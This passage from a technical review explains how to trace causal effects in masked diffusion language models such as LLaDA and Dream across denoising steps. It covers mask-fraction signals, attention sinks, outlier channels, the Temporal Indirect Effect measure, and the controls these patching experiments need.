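Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, found a similar signal in six masked diffusion models with two or three attention layers and no MLPs. They trained a linear probe to predict the fraction of masked tokens from a single position. On the input vectors its $R^2$ was about 0, as expected, since one token gives no information about the others. After the first attention layer it was between 0.82 and 0.91 at both masked and visible positions.

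One attention head could be enough to compute this signal. All masks have nearly the same input vector, so if a head attends evenly to the whole sequence, the masks' contribution to its output is proportional to their number. This is only a possible mechanism, and Rulli and colleagues leave open which circuit computes the signal in the large models.

Catruna and Radoi then tested whether the signal affects predictions. When they masked more of the distant words but kept the words around one masked position visible, the entropy of the prediction rose by 0.29 to 0.45 nats (units of the natural logarithm). The signal may not explain this rise, since the distant words may have helped with the prediction. Their next experiment kept the input fixed. They copied the part of the vector that lies along the mask-fraction direction from a heavily masked run to the same position in a lightly masked run.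 The entropy moved between 13% and 88% of the way towards its value in the heavily masked run, with a mean of about 40%. An equally large change in a random direction had little effect.

The researchers expected only a partial effect because they changed one position after the first layer, and later attention layers could still read the true mask fraction from the other positions. The mask-fraction signal seems to affect how certain the models are more than what they can retrieve. The models could still copy a token from a repeated passage at 90% masking, provided the neighbouring tokens stayed visible.

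### Why an early patch may appear to do nothing

In the large models, Rulli and colleagues found that steering in the early layers had about the same effect as adding random vectors. To find out why, they steered LLaDA-1.5 at layer 6 and applied their probes to all the later layers. In the first of these layers, the probes gave different estimates of progress for the steered and clean runs, but the gap shrank with depth and had almost disappeared by the final blocks.

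The main exception was a target of 100%, where the disturbance lasted until layer 31 with steering at an early denoising step but faded within a few layers with steering at later steps. This doesn't necessarily mean the model corrects disturbances better late in generation, because moving a response from 10% to 100% requires a larger change than moving it from 90% to 100%.

Rulli and colleagues interpret the shrinking gap as correction, in which later layers compute progress again and override the altered value. This is plausible because the masks are still in the input, where attention can count them. They also found that the progress signals in the attention and MLP outputs point in nearly opposite directions, which they suggest may help with the correction. Simple dilution could also contribute, because in many transformers the residual stream grows with depth, so an added vector of fixed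 size makes up a smaller share of it at each layer. Following a random vector of the same size through the layers would show how much of the decline is due to dilution.

In either case, an early patch may give a null result because the model doesn't use the patched information, or because it uses the information but restores the original value before the last layer. Repeating the patch at later layers helps distinguish these explanations. A stricter test holds the patched value in place at every later layer, much as Guo and colleagues held the late layers at their damaged values.

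Some early patches do not fade. Guo and colleagues restored the early layers at the subject, and the effect persisted. The subject's name was missing from the input in their damaged run, so later layers could not reconstruct it, whereas the model can recompute the mask fraction at any layer. Patches between steps will often behave more like patches to the mask fraction, because the prompt and the committed tokens remain visible.

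### How similar are the vectors?

Zhong and colleagues compared the last-layer vectors of LLaDA-8B-Instruct at consecutive steps while it solved ten GSM8K problems, writing 128 tokens in 64 steps. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, was between 0.96 and 0.99. This might suggest that vectors from neighbouring steps are interchangeable.

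The average cosine similarity includes the prompt, whose tokens never change, and the sampler filled only two positions per step. Most positions therefore held the same token or mask in both inputs, and the average could easily hide larger changes at the two positions that had just received a token. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.98 still differ by a fifth of that length. The measurement also covers only the last layer and consecutive steps, so it gives no information about a patch from step 5 to step 40.

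Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA-8B-Instruct with an added module that feeds the last-layer vectors of one denoising step into the first layer of the next. On Countdown, a set of arithmetic puzzles, the model's score rose from 21.5% to 29.3%, compared with 25.4% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. On GSM8K the module made almost no difference, with 83.5% against 83.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. The previous step's vectors thus contain information that the next step can use, at least for some tasks. But the module had to learn how to use them, so these results don't show that a model without this fine-tuning would handle a directly copied vector normally.

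Another reason cosine similarity is a poor guide in LLaDA's early layers is that one channel, meaning one of the numbers that make up each vector, dominates there. In *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*, Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026) found that channel 3848 is up to five times as large as the next largest outlier and stays large at all positions through roughly the first half of the layers. This makes the vectors in different early layers look almost identical.

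A single large channel can make two vectors look similar even when they have nothing else in common. Suppose two vectors both have the value 10 in one channel, and their remaining parts have length 5 and are perpendicular to each other. Their cosine is $100/(100+25) = 0.8$. When Conzelmann and colleagues left out channel 3848, the similarity between LLaDA's layers fell, though these layers still resembled each other more than those of Llama-3.1-8B did. The researchers compared layers rather than denoising steps, but the same calculation applies to both. Masking part of the text hardly changed the pattern, so the channel probably stays large throughout generation and would also make early-layer vectors from different steps look alike.

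Removing channel 3848 from LLaDA lowered its accuracy on a small subset of GSM8K from 83% to 0%, and the model answered one question by repeating the word "buy". Removing the largest channel in Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy by four percentage points. An ablation or burst of noise that happens to change channel 3848 could therefore make LLaDA fail for reasons unrelated to the fact under study.

It's unclear how general LLaDA's pattern is. Dream lacks it, and its layers instead resemble those of Qwen2.5, the model it was initialized from. Conzelmann and colleagues also trained two 160-million-parameter models that differed only in their training objective. The diffusion model's early layers were more similar to each other than the autoregressive model's (0.877 against 0.818), which supports their view that diffusion training makes early layers more redundant. Neither model had the giant channel,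 which they expected at such a small size, but this leaves LLaDA as the only example. iLLaDA would be a natural model to check next because it is similar in size and was also trained from scratch.

### Moving attention sinks

Attention patterns can change abruptly even when most vectors change little. In autoregressive models, the attention sink is usually a fixed token at the start of the text. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (Rulli, Petruzzi et al., 2025) found that sinks in diffusion models often move. In LLaDA, they tend to shift to the right as the sampler completes successive blocks. One LLaDA sink appeared at step 96 and was gone at step 97. In Dream, sinks often start at the rightmost mask and move left. MMaDA, a multimodal model built from LLaDA, has mostly fixed sinks.

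*One Token Is Enough* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. Attention weights must add up to 1, so a head has to attend somewhere even when no token holds useful information. Attending to a token with a small value vector, the vector that attention passes on, does the least harm. The average length of these vectors was 2.36 at sinks and 7.60 elsewhere in LLaDA, and 3.15 and 7.79 in Dream. In the earlier study, masks made up about 37% of sinks in LLaDA and 32% in Dream. When the sampler fills a mask that serves as a sink, the head has to attend to another position.

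Changes in attention sinks between denoising steps create a problem for patching. A position may be a mask and a sink at step 32 but contain a word at step 33. Copying its step-32 vector into step 33 could recreate the sink and draw attention away from other tokens across the sequence. The output would then change for reasons unrelated to any fact represented at that position.

Diffusion models seem to depend less on any single attention sink than autoregressive models do. In the sink study, blocking attention to the strongest sink lowered LLaDA's GSM8K score from 76% to 75% and Dream's from 82% to 79%, but Llama-3.1-8B's from 85% to 2%. Blocking ten sinks lowered LLaDA's score to 55% and Dream's to 75%. However, the researchers chose which sinks to block using the previous step's attention pattern. If a sink had already moved, they blocked its old position and left the new one open, so the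 test may overstate how well the diffusion models perform without sinks.

### Controls for patches between steps

The most direct control is to patch between inputs with equal mask fractions. Runs on two prompts have equal fractions at the same step if they have the same response length and fill the same number of tokens per step. Within one run, the fraction differs between steps, but a researcher can construct two inputs with equal fractions. To study the effect of committing "Lumpur", one input could show "Lumpur" and mask an unrelated word, while the other masks "Lumpur" and shows the unrelated word.

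When the fractions have to differ, the researcher can subtract the step mean. To move a vector from step $s$ to step $t$, one would insert

$$h_s + (m_t - m_s)$$

in place of the vector at step $t$, where $h_s$ is the copied vector and $m_s$ and $m_t$ are the two steps' averages at that layer. This is Rulli and colleagues' swap applied to a transplanted vector. The averages should come from positions of the same kind, masked or filled, for the reason given above. Even then, the subtraction removes only what is typical of a step. It can't remove a sink that appears at different positions in different texts.

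Some controls that follow from these results are already used, mostly for other purposes. The rest are inferences that these studies did not test on patches between steps.

| Control | Problem it addresses | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of masks | Differences in mask fraction | Park and Jo and Catruna and Radoi use it within a single pass |
| Random vector of equal size | Effects that any disturbance of that size would cause | Rulli and colleagues and Catruna and Radoi use it |
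| Similarity without the largest channel | Inflated cosines in LLaDA's early layers | Conzelmann and colleagues use it to compare layers |
| Subtracting the step mean | The typical progress signal in a copied vector | Inference; Rulli and colleagues use the same arithmetic for steering |
| Vector from an unrelated text at the same source step | Progress information that has an effect without the fact | Inference |
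| Repeating a patch at later layers | Correction of an early patch | Inference from the layer-6 result |
| Locating the sinks at both steps | Accidental changes to attention | Inference |

When Catruna and Radoi varied which neighbours of a masked token were visible, they added masks at distant positions to keep the total number of masks the same. Guo and colleagues' trace lacks this control. Park and Jo's normalisation of effects can't replace it because it doesn't correct for a difference in denoising progress.

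Some traces across time don't need the step-mean correction. *TimeROME-DLM* (2026) inserts a state at one denoising step and measures the answer's log-probability at later steps. If the inserted state comes from the same step of another run, and both runs have the same number of masks at that step, its progress signal already matches the run receiving it. The signals differ only when the state comes from a different stage of generation.

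## How is an effect traced across denoising steps?

In plain masked decoding, each denoising step passes only the partly filled text to the next, and the model's hidden states are discarded. A patch in step 3 can therefore affect step 4 only by changing what the sampler writes into the response. If the patch doesn't change the text, it has no effect on later steps, even if it shifted the probabilities a lot.

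### Tokens as the only channel

Let $x_k$ be the sequence that enters step $k$. The network $f$ converts it into logits, the scores that become token probabilities, and the sampler $S$ produces the next sequence:

$$\text{logits}_k = f(x_k), \qquad x_{k+1} = S(x_k, \text{logits}_k, \xi_k)$$

Here $\xi_k$ stands for any random numbers the sampler draws. *Learned Relay Representations for Forward-Thinking Discrete Diffusion Models* (Rozonover, Minniti and colleagues, 2026) describes the update in much the same way and calls the loss of the hidden states a "hard reset".

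Patching one activation at step $k$ only, with no changes to later passes, affects later steps only if it changes which tokens the sampler commits at step $k$ or where it commits them. The patch changes $\text{logits}_k$, but if the sampler still commits the same tokens at the same positions, $x_{k+1}$ is the same as in the unpatched run. The network then computes the same logits from $x_{k+1}$, and with the same random numbers the sampler makes the same choices at that step and every later one.

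The argument assumes that the model and the sampler store nothing besides the sequence. Several common decoding methods, described below, break that assumption.

The tokens sampled at one denoising step carry little information to the next. If the sampler fills 2 of 128 masks from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it can choose among 8,128 pairs of positions and 10 billion pairs of tokens, so the step passes on at most about 46 bits. The discarded vectors contain thousands of numbers at every position. *Coevolutionary Continuous Discrete Diffusion* (2025) includes a proof that, at a single position, the sampled token can't carry more information about the logits than its own entropy. *Loopholing Discrete Diffusion* (Jo, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two candidate tokens, where one prediction is [0.49, 0.51] and another is [0.20, 0.80]. If the sampler draws the second token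 in both cases, the next step can't distinguish the near tie from the confident prediction.

*MetaState* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the same loss in a real run. The first pass over a fully masked response already predicted "breakfast every morning", but the sampler kept only "breakfast", so the model had to predict the other two words again. On GSM8K, 63% of LLaDA-Instruct's final answers were correct after 256 steps, but for 79% of the problems at least one intermediate prediction of the full text had been correct. Some of those correct predictions may be lucky guesses among many attempts, so the gap doesn't measure how much the discarded states would have helped. Still, a correct answer in one pass often fails to reach the finished text, and the same can happen to a correct answer that a patch produces.

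Each denoising step recomputes its vectors from nearly the same tokens as the step before. That is enough to make consecutive steps' vectors highly similar, even without a second channel.

A patch's effect carries forward differently in an autoregressive model with the usual cache. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) patches the residual stream of an autoregressive model at one layer and one generation step, then lets the model continue writing. If the model uses a cache, the patched pass stores altered keys and values, and later tokens attend to them. The patch can then influence the fifth token even if it didn't change the first.

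### A patch below the threshold

In this example, a model is responding to "What is the capital of Italy?" and the answer goes in one masked position. At each step, a greedy sampler fills only the position where the model is most confident. The probabilities are invented.

| Run | "Rome" | "Paris" | Best candidate at any other mask | Committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | "Rome" |
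| Patch A | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.30 | "Rome" |
| Patch B | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.30 | "Paris" |
| Patch A with a stronger rival elsewhere | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.395 | The rival token |

Patch A shrinks the gap between "Rome" and "Paris" from five percentage points to one, and nothing changes in any later step. Patch B raises the probability of "Paris" by only three points more than Patch A does, yet every later input contains "Paris" instead of "Rome". In the last row, "Rome" is still the most likely token at its position, but the patch lowers its confidence enough that the sampler fills another position first. Without the patch, the sampler would have filled in "Rome" first, because its confidence would have been 0.40, compared with 0.395 at the other position.

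Effects on later steps therefore jump as a patch gets stronger, while the effect within the patched step changes smoothly. A null result at later steps may only mean that the patch was too weak to change any of the sampler's choices, so it doesn't show that the patched activation is irrelevant to the answer. Averages are also harder to interpret, because a mean effect of 0.5 nats over eight facts could come from 0.5 nats on each fact, or from 4 nats on one fact and exactly zero on the other seven.

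### Four different effects

"The effect of a patch at step $k$" can mean several things once later steps are involved. Let $L(x)$ be the log-probability of the answer at the readout position when the model's input is the sequence $x$, and let $L^*(x)$ be the same quantity with the patch active in that forward pass. The input at step $j$ is $x_j$ in the unpatched run and $x'_j$ in the patched run. In causal tracing, the unpatched run is the corrupted run with nothing restored.

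| What the researcher wants to know | Effect | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| How the patch changes its own pass | $L^*(x_k) - L(x_k)$ | Park and Jo and Guo and colleagues publish versions that use probabilities instead of logarithms |
| How it changes a later step on a free-running trajectory | $L(x'_j) - L(x_j)$ | *TimeROME-DLM* describes it in words |
| How it changes a later step on a fixed trajectory | $L(x_j) - L(x_j) = 0$ | Inference from the update rule |
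| How a patch repeated at every step changes step $j$ | $L^*(x'_j) - L(x_j)$ | Inference; published work repeats interventions mainly for steering and editing |

Park and Jo measured the within-step effect, as did Guo and colleagues. It is the most sensitive of the four effects because it doesn't depend on the sampler, but it is also the least informative about the finished text.

The free-running effect includes everything that follows from changes in which tokens are generated and in what order. It is the right measure of what the patch does to generation, but a poor guide to where the model computes the answer, because patching the same activation has a large effect when two candidates are nearly tied and none when one is far ahead.

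In plain masked decoding, a single patch has no effect on later steps if the trajectory is held fixed, because the later passes receive the same tokens and contain no patch. In an autoregressive model with a cache, the patch can also affect later steps through the altered keys and values, and holding the later tokens fixed can isolate that contribution. Measuring the effect in masked decoding is still a useful check on the code, since a non-zero result would indicate a bug or a hidden channel.

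Fixed trajectories become informative when the patch is active at every step. The difference $L^*(x_j) - L(x_j)$ then gives the patch's direct effect on each pass, without any contribution from changed tokens. In a free-running trajectory, a repeated patch acts both directly and through the tokens, and a simple identity separates the two:

$$L^*(x'_j) - L(x_j) = [L^*(x'_j) - L(x'_j)] + [L(x'_j) - L(x_j)]$$

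Suppose "Rome" has a probability of 0.30 at step 5 in the unpatched run. The probability is 0.45 when the model reads the patched run's tokens with the patch off, and 0.60 with the patch on. The changed tokens then account for $\ln(0.45/0.30) = 0.405$ nats and the active patch for $\ln(0.60/0.45) = 0.288$, which add up to 0.693. The split isn't unique, because the patch might have a different direct effect when the model reads the unpatched run's tokens. Measuring $L^*(x_j)$ would show the size of that difference.

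Repeated interventions are common. *DLM-Scope* (2026) steers Dream by intervening at every denoising step, either at all positions or only at those where the chosen feature is most active. The second option reselects the positions at each step, so where it intervenes depends on the trajectory. The edit in *TimeROME-DLM* also acts at every step, and limiting it to one step cut its effect from 83 nats to 32. Because a repeated patch acts at many steps, it has more chances to act on the pass in which the sampler commits the answer, but it can't show which step mattered.

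### Remasking, blocks and stored states

In standard masked diffusion, a token stays fixed once the sampler has filled its position, as *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes. Some samplers instead mask committed tokens again and let the model revise them. (In LLaDA, "remasking" normally refers instead to discarding low-confidence predictions before they enter the next input.) If the sampler chooses what to remask using only the current sequence and logits, the update rule still holds, so a patch must still change the sequence to have a later effect. However, that effect can disappear if the sampler remasks the changed token.

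If a sampler stores each token's confidence when it commits the token, a patch can affect later steps through the stored confidences as well as the tokens. Patch A would leave "Rome" in place but lower its stored confidence from 0.40 to 0.39, which could determine whether the sampler masks "Rome" again ten steps later. A researcher who compares only the tokens would miss this change.

Block-wise decoding limits which positions can carry an effect to later steps. *TraceQuery* (2026) uses a notation that covers decoding with and without blocks, in which the decoding policy selects a set $\mathcal{A}_t$ of masked positions to commit at step $t$. Under block-wise decoding, $\mathcal{A}_t$ can contain only positions in the current block. Suppose LLaDA writes 128 tokens in blocks of 32 and the answer belongs at position 40. A patch during the first block could raise the probability of "Rome" at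 that position from 0.10 to 0.90 and still have no effect on any later step, because the sampler can't commit position 40 yet. The patch could affect the second block only by changing a token in the first. A researcher who finds that facts become "available" at a certain step should therefore check whether that step is just the start of the answer's block.

Caching creates a more serious exception. A bidirectional model cannot cache keys and values exactly, but several decoders save time by reusing old ones as an approximation. If the patched pass writes to such a cache and later passes read from it, the patch affects them without changing any token. The state passed between steps then consists of both the sequence and the cache. Refreshing the cache after the patched step in both runs removes this route.

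Even an exact shortcut can make a patch intended for one step act over several. A sampling algorithm in *Your Absorbing Discrete Diffusion Secretly Models the Conditional Distributions of Clean Data* (2024) reruns the network only after a token has changed, since the same sequence always gives the same output. Some steps fill no positions, so the sampler reuses the previous output. If that output came from a patched pass, the sampler keeps drawing from it until a token changes.

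Some new models are designed to carry hidden states from one step to the next. Rozonover and colleagues add the last-layer vectors of one pass to the input of the next, so the state of a run includes both the tokens and the vectors. In Jo and colleagues' design, each step outputs a sampled token and a continuous vector. Zhong and colleagues added a module to LLaDA for the same purpose. In all three designs, a patch too weak to change a token can still influence the next step.

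Xia and colleagues' memory module is especially useful for comparison because it leaves the weights of LLaDA and Dream frozen and adds only 0.6% more parameters. The memory consists of 64 vectors, updated after every pass. To test what it contains, they trained a simple scorer to pick out the correct intermediate results of a GSM8K problem from a list of candidate numbers. They measured its performance by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 when a correct number always comes first and 0.5 when it always comes second. For LLaDA, the scorer reached 0.59 on numbers that did not yet appear in the decoded text, while the best control reached 0.36. The memory evidently carries information that the visible tokens lack. Running the same patch with the memory on and off would show how much of an effect travels through it, but none of these published experiments does so.

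### The Temporal Indirect Effect

Yao and colleagues, in *TimeROME-DLM*, extend causal tracing to later steps with a measure they call the Temporal Indirect Effect (TIE). It compares three complete runs on the same prompt:

- The clean run stores the activations at the subject's tokens for every layer and denoising step. It stores the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output separately.
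- The corrupted run adds Gaussian noise to the subject's input vectors at every step. The model commits its own tokens from this noisy input, so the text can diverge from the clean run.
- The patched run repeats the corrupted run but restores the clean activations of all the subject's tokens at one layer $\ell$, one step $k$ and one module $m$. It then continues freely.

For an answer $o$ and a later step $k'$, they define

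$$\text{TIE}(\ell,k,m,k') = \log p(o \mid do(h_{\ell,k,m} = h^{\text{clean}}_{\ell,k,m}),\, x^{\text{corr}}_{k'}) - \log p(o \mid x^{\text{corr}}_{k'})$$

The $do$ expression means that the researcher sets the activation $h$ to its clean value, and $x^{\text{corr}}_{k'}$ is the corrupted run's sequence at step $k'$. They then combine the effects on all later steps into a weighted sum:

$$\overline{\text{TIE}}(\ell,k,m) = \sum_{k'>k} w_{k,k'}\,\text{TIE}(\ell,k,m,k'), \qquad w_{k,k'} \propto e^{-\tau(k'-k)}$$

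The constant $\tau$ sets how quickly the weights decay. If $\tau = \ln 2$, each step counts half as much as the one before it, so three later steps have weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Patches that act soon therefore score higher. A patch that changes an early word but affects the answer only five steps later scores low, even if it determines the final answer.

Yao and colleagues applied the trace to LLaDA-8B-Base with eight denoising steps, numbered 0 to 7. They averaged the results over eight facts from TOFU, a set of invented author biographies that a model can know only from fine-tuning. The effect was strongest in the residual stream, at layers 8 to 19 and steps 1 and 2. Individual attention and MLP outputs had much smaller effects. The researchers conclude that facts in diffusion models are localized to particular denoising steps as well as particular layers.

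### What the formula measures

Both terms of the printed formula use $x^{\text{corr}}_{k'}$, the token sequence of the corrupted run, so the formula taken literally describes a fixed trajectory. Because the patch is active only in step $k$ and the pass at step $k'$ reads the same tokens in both terms, the difference is exactly zero for every layer, module and step. The published map isn't zero everywhere, so the researchers must have computed something else.

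Their prose describes a free-running trajectory, in which the model goes on committing its own tokens after the patch and the effect spreads through the rest of the run. They also say that they restore the clean activation only at the chosen layer and step, which fits this reading. The first term should then contain the patched run's own sequence, and $x^{\text{corr}}$ is loose notation for "a run with a noisy subject". The code may instead have inserted the stored activation again at step $k'$, which would make the printed formula meaningful as a repeated patch, but that contradicts their description of the implementation. The free-running reading is therefore more likely. The code should settle the matter, and the researchers plan to release their experimental artifacts once a venue accepts the paper.

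If this is correct, every non-zero value in the map comes from a changed commitment, and the map shows where a patch can change the sampler's choices in a corrupted run. Those locations are related to where the model recalls the fact, but they also depend on how close the competing candidates were. Noise on the subject probably makes close candidates more common, because it removes the information that would have favored one answer.

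### Does the map locate facts in time?

Restoring activations after step 0 creates a problem that single-pass tracing doesn't have. At step 0, the clean and corrupted runs contain the same tokens because the response is all masks. From step 1 onwards, the tokens may differ. Suppose the clean run commits "Rome" in step 0. Bidirectional attention then allows the subject's vectors in step 1 to take in information from "Rome" in the response. Copying those vectors into the corrupted run may therefore carry over the answer itself, along with whatever the model recalled from the subject.

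The strong effects begin at step 1, the first step at which this leak is possible. That could be a coincidence, because the answer may not be determined until then, in which case a patch at step 0 comes too early to change it. A modified clean run would distinguish the two explanations. The researcher would feed the corrupted run's own tokens to the model without noise on the subject, and take the clean activations from that pass instead of from a separate trajectory. The restored vectors would then differ from the corrupted ones only because of the noise. This adds just eight passes per fact.

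The leak might also explain why the band starts at layer 8. Restoring the residual stream at all the subject's tokens after the first layer should undo nearly all the noise in that pass, because only one layer of attention has spread it to other positions. In Guo and colleagues' single-pass trace, restoring the subject's residual stream recovered most of the lost probability from the earliest layers onwards, which fits this expectation. If early and middle layers restore the answer equally well within the pass, they should also lead to similar commitments. But information from committed answer tokens might need several layers to build up at the subject. The maps could also differ for other reasons, including using noise instead of masks and fine-tuned facts instead of pretrained ones.

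Yao and colleagues also claim that diffusion models lack the site that Meng and colleagues found at a particular subject token in GPT-2 XL. Their map can't show this, because its axes are layer and denoising step and every patch restores all the subject's tokens together, so positions are never compared. Park and Jo did compare positions and found the peak at the last subject token in most of the diffusion models they traced. The weak MLP effects in the map aren't evidence against recall in the MLPs either. Yao and colleagues restored one MLP output at a time, and Guo and colleagues found that a single MLP in LLaDA recovers at most about 3% of the lost probability. A change that small will rarely alter which token the model commits, so a free-running trace will usually record it as zero.

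Eight facts are also very few for a map with 768 combinations of layer, module and step. To choose where to edit, the researchers average the absolute value of the effect, so a patch that makes the right answer much less likely counts as much as one that restores it. Random changes in the tokens would then raise the score instead of averaging out. The map would be easier to judge if the paper reported the share of patches that changed any token and the size of the effect when they did.

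### Diverging runs and random draws

Once a patch has changed a token, the two runs have different inputs, and the difference between them can grow or disappear over later steps. If the patch only delays "Rome" by one step, the two runs may soon contain the same tokens again, and from then on they are identical if decoding is greedy. If the patch instead produces a wrong word, the runs stay different unless the sampler can remask it. Comparing the two sequences after every step therefore shows whether the patch's effect was temporary or permanent.

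The order in which tokens are committed can affect the generated text. In one test in *Token Commitment as a Control Surface for Steering Masked Diffusion Generation* (2026), LLaDA scored 0.41 for the target sentiment with a random commitment order and 0.70 with an order chosen to favour the target, with no change to its activations. A patch that alters confidences at many positions could similarly affect the text by changing this order, without changing what the model recalls.

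Random sampling also makes the patched and unpatched runs diverge. In the example above, Patch A shifted only about three percentage points of probability between tokens. If the two runs draw their tokens independently, they will still commit different tokens at that position about two thirds of the time. With the best possible pairing of random draws, they would differ only about 3% of the time. Without pairing, most of the measured divergence would therefore come from random sampling rather than the patch.

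Setting the same seed at the start may not be enough, because if one run draws more random numbers than the other in some step, all its later draws shift. It is safer to assign each random number to a fixed step, position and candidate token. The noise added to the subject must also be the same in both runs. Where pairing isn't possible, the researcher needs many samples and a baseline for ordinary variation. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, which does this for an autoregressive model, uses the rate of correct answers when the prompt is resampled without a patch. Greedy decoding avoids random draws, but it makes the threshold between no effect and a large one completely sharp.

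### Reading an answer that is already there

TIE measures the answer's log-probability at later steps, when the sampler may already have filled the answer position. A filled position is no longer a valid place to read the answer, because the log-probability there may mostly reflect copying of the visible token. Zhong and colleagues decoded LLaDA's intermediate layers and found that predictions matched the final text more often at filled positions than at masked ones, which they attribute to the extra evidence from the visible token.

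Copying can turn a small change into a large measured effect. Suppose a patch switches the sampler's choice from "Paris" to "Rome" by a margin of three percentage points. At the next step, the patched run contains "Rome" and gives it a probability of 0.99 at that position, while the corrupted run contains "Paris" and gives "Rome" 0.001. The difference is $\ln(0.99/0.001) = 6.9$ nats, nearly all of which comes from copying the token already there. The problem is most extreme at the last step, because Yao and colleagues define the sequence at the end of the sum as fully decoded, so no masked position remains from which to read the answer.

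One way around this is to stop measuring when either run fills the position and record which token it received. This takes little compute, but it gives only a yes or no for each fact after that point. Another is to copy the sequence at each later step, mask the answer position again in the copy, and run one extra pass on it to see how strongly the rest of the text supports the answer. Both runs need the same treatment so that they have equal numbers of masks. Because this masking is done on a copy, it does not change the run itself, unlike the remasking interventions in *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models* (2026).

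The third option is to score the whole finished response, which also works when the patched run puts the answer in a different place. This score is the closest to what a user would notice, but it mixes the patch's effect on the answer with its effect on the surrounding text. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) points out that once an answer token is visible and stays visible, the model generates all later text with that token in context. An explanation that agrees with "Paris" after the patch is therefore not evidence that the patch changed the model's reasoning.

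### The number of passes

A full trace of one fact over 32 layers, 3 modules and 8 steps requires $32 \times 3 \times 8 = 768$ patched runs. If each started from the beginning, that would take 6,144 forward passes. The patched run is identical to the corrupted run before step $k$, so it can start from the saved sequence at that step. A patch at step 0 then needs eight passes, a patch at step 1 needs seven, and so on:

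$$32 \times 3 \times (8+7+6+5+4+3+2+1) = 96 \times 36 = 3{,}456$$

The clean and corrupted runs add another 16 passes. A trace within a single pass needs 96 patched passes and 2 others, so following the effects over eight steps takes about 35 times as many. The number of passes grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. With 64 steps, the setting that Zhong and colleagues used for LLaDA, the formula gives 199,680 patched passes per fact. Tracing each subject token separately would multiply these figures, and the extra readout passes would add to them.

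For greedy or properly paired runs, the update rule lets the researcher skip many passes. After the patched pass, the researcher can compare the new sequence with the one in the corrupted run. If they match, all later effects are zero and the run can stop. Each of the 768 patches still needs one pass. If one patch in ten changes a commitment, and these patches are spread evenly over the steps, about 269 more passes are needed, for a total of 1,037 instead of 3,456. The comparison also gives the share of patches that changed a token.

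Gradients can't replace these runs. Within a single forward pass, Park and Jo's gradient method needs only one backward pass to cover all layers, but across steps the gradient would have to go through the sampler's choice of tokens. A tiny change in the logits normally changes no token, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Rozonover and colleagues handle this in training by treating the committed tokens as fixed, so that gradients flow between steps only through the vectors their model carries forward. A standard masked diffusion model doesn't carry such vectors forward, so gradients have no path between its steps.

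### The contrast with image diffusion

Image diffusion models also generate over many steps, but they pass a continuous array of numbers, the latent, from one step to the next. A typical update adds a multiple of the network's output to the current latent, so a patch that slightly changes the output changes the next latent proportionally. Small effects therefore carry forward without having to cross a threshold, and later steps can amplify or dampen them.

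Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, blocked whichever position received the most attention in each attention head at each denoising step of Stable Diffusion 3. They then compared the image with one generated from the same prompt and random seed without blocking. Across 553 prompts, blocking this position in one middle layer did not measurably change how well the images matched their prompts. The images did change, however, by about six times as much as when the researchers blocked the same number of random positions.

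Tracing an effect in an image model nearly always reveals some later difference, and the researcher has to decide whether it matters for the content of the image. In a masked diffusion language model, many patches change nothing in the rest of the run, and the others replace or move whole words. Methods that rely on small effects accumulating over time transfer from images to text only if the language model has a continuous state in which those effects can accumulate.

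## What happens when committed tokens or their order are changed?

An activation patch reaches later denoising steps only through the tokens the sampler commits, so researchers can also change the visible sequence directly. They can mask a filled position again, replace its token, or control which positions the sampler may fill first.

### What each intervention isolates

Masking a committed token again measures the effect of losing its evidence, while replacing it with another token adds the effect of wrong evidence. If a researcher masks "Kuala" in a half-finished response, the model may choose a different word at that position (a direct effect) and may fill the remaining masks differently (a collateral effect). Masking also raises the mask fraction, which can lower the model's confidence everywhere. Replacing "Kuala" with "Kota" keeps the mask fraction the same but gives the model wrong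 evidence. *Remask, Don't Replace* (2026) makes this distinction between masking and replacement, and warns that even a mask isn't always neutral context.

Forcing an order affects tokens only indirectly. If the sampler has to fill in the answer late, the model predicts the answer from more text, and the text filled in first can't be influenced by a visible answer. A gain in accuracy could come from either change.

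Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys (2026), in *Commitment Before Realization*, use a measure that suits all these interventions. For a partly filled sequence $x$ at step $t$, they define

$$q_t(x) = P(\text{the finished text succeeds} \mid x_t = x)$$

and estimate it by completing the same sequence many times. If $q$ is 0.80 with "Kuala" visible and 0.55 with that position masked, the visible word adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success under that sampler. When nobody intervenes, $q$ can rise or fall in a single run, but its expected value at the next step equals its present value. With greedy decoding there is only one possible completion, so $q$ is always 0 or 1.

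### When predictions settle

In *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models*, Lu masked 40% of the tokens in short Wikipedia passages and had LLaDA-8B-Base restore them in 32 steps. He recorded when each prediction settled, meaning the earliest step after which the top candidate never changed. A prediction can settle before the sampler fills the position.

Numbers settled first, at step 3.4 on average, followed by nouns (4.1), verbs (4.5), function words such as "the" (4.9) and punctuation (5.0). This order was stable over three runs, but the averages span less than two steps. Each passage had only about nine masks, so on average at least 22 of the 32 steps filled nothing.

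Predictions that settled early were more often correct, but accuracy didn't fall steadily with settling time. In one run, 62.2% of the predictions that settled at step 0 matched the original word, compared with 30.9% of those that settled in steps 5 to 9 and 49.3% from step 10 onwards. A summary table in the same paper gives slightly different figures for that run (63.0%, 29.8% and 47.3%). The rise from step 10 onwards may not be real, since a coarser split into early, middle and late predictions gives 62.8%, 35.1% and 33.8%. Matching the original word is also a strict test, because a different word may fit the passage equally well.

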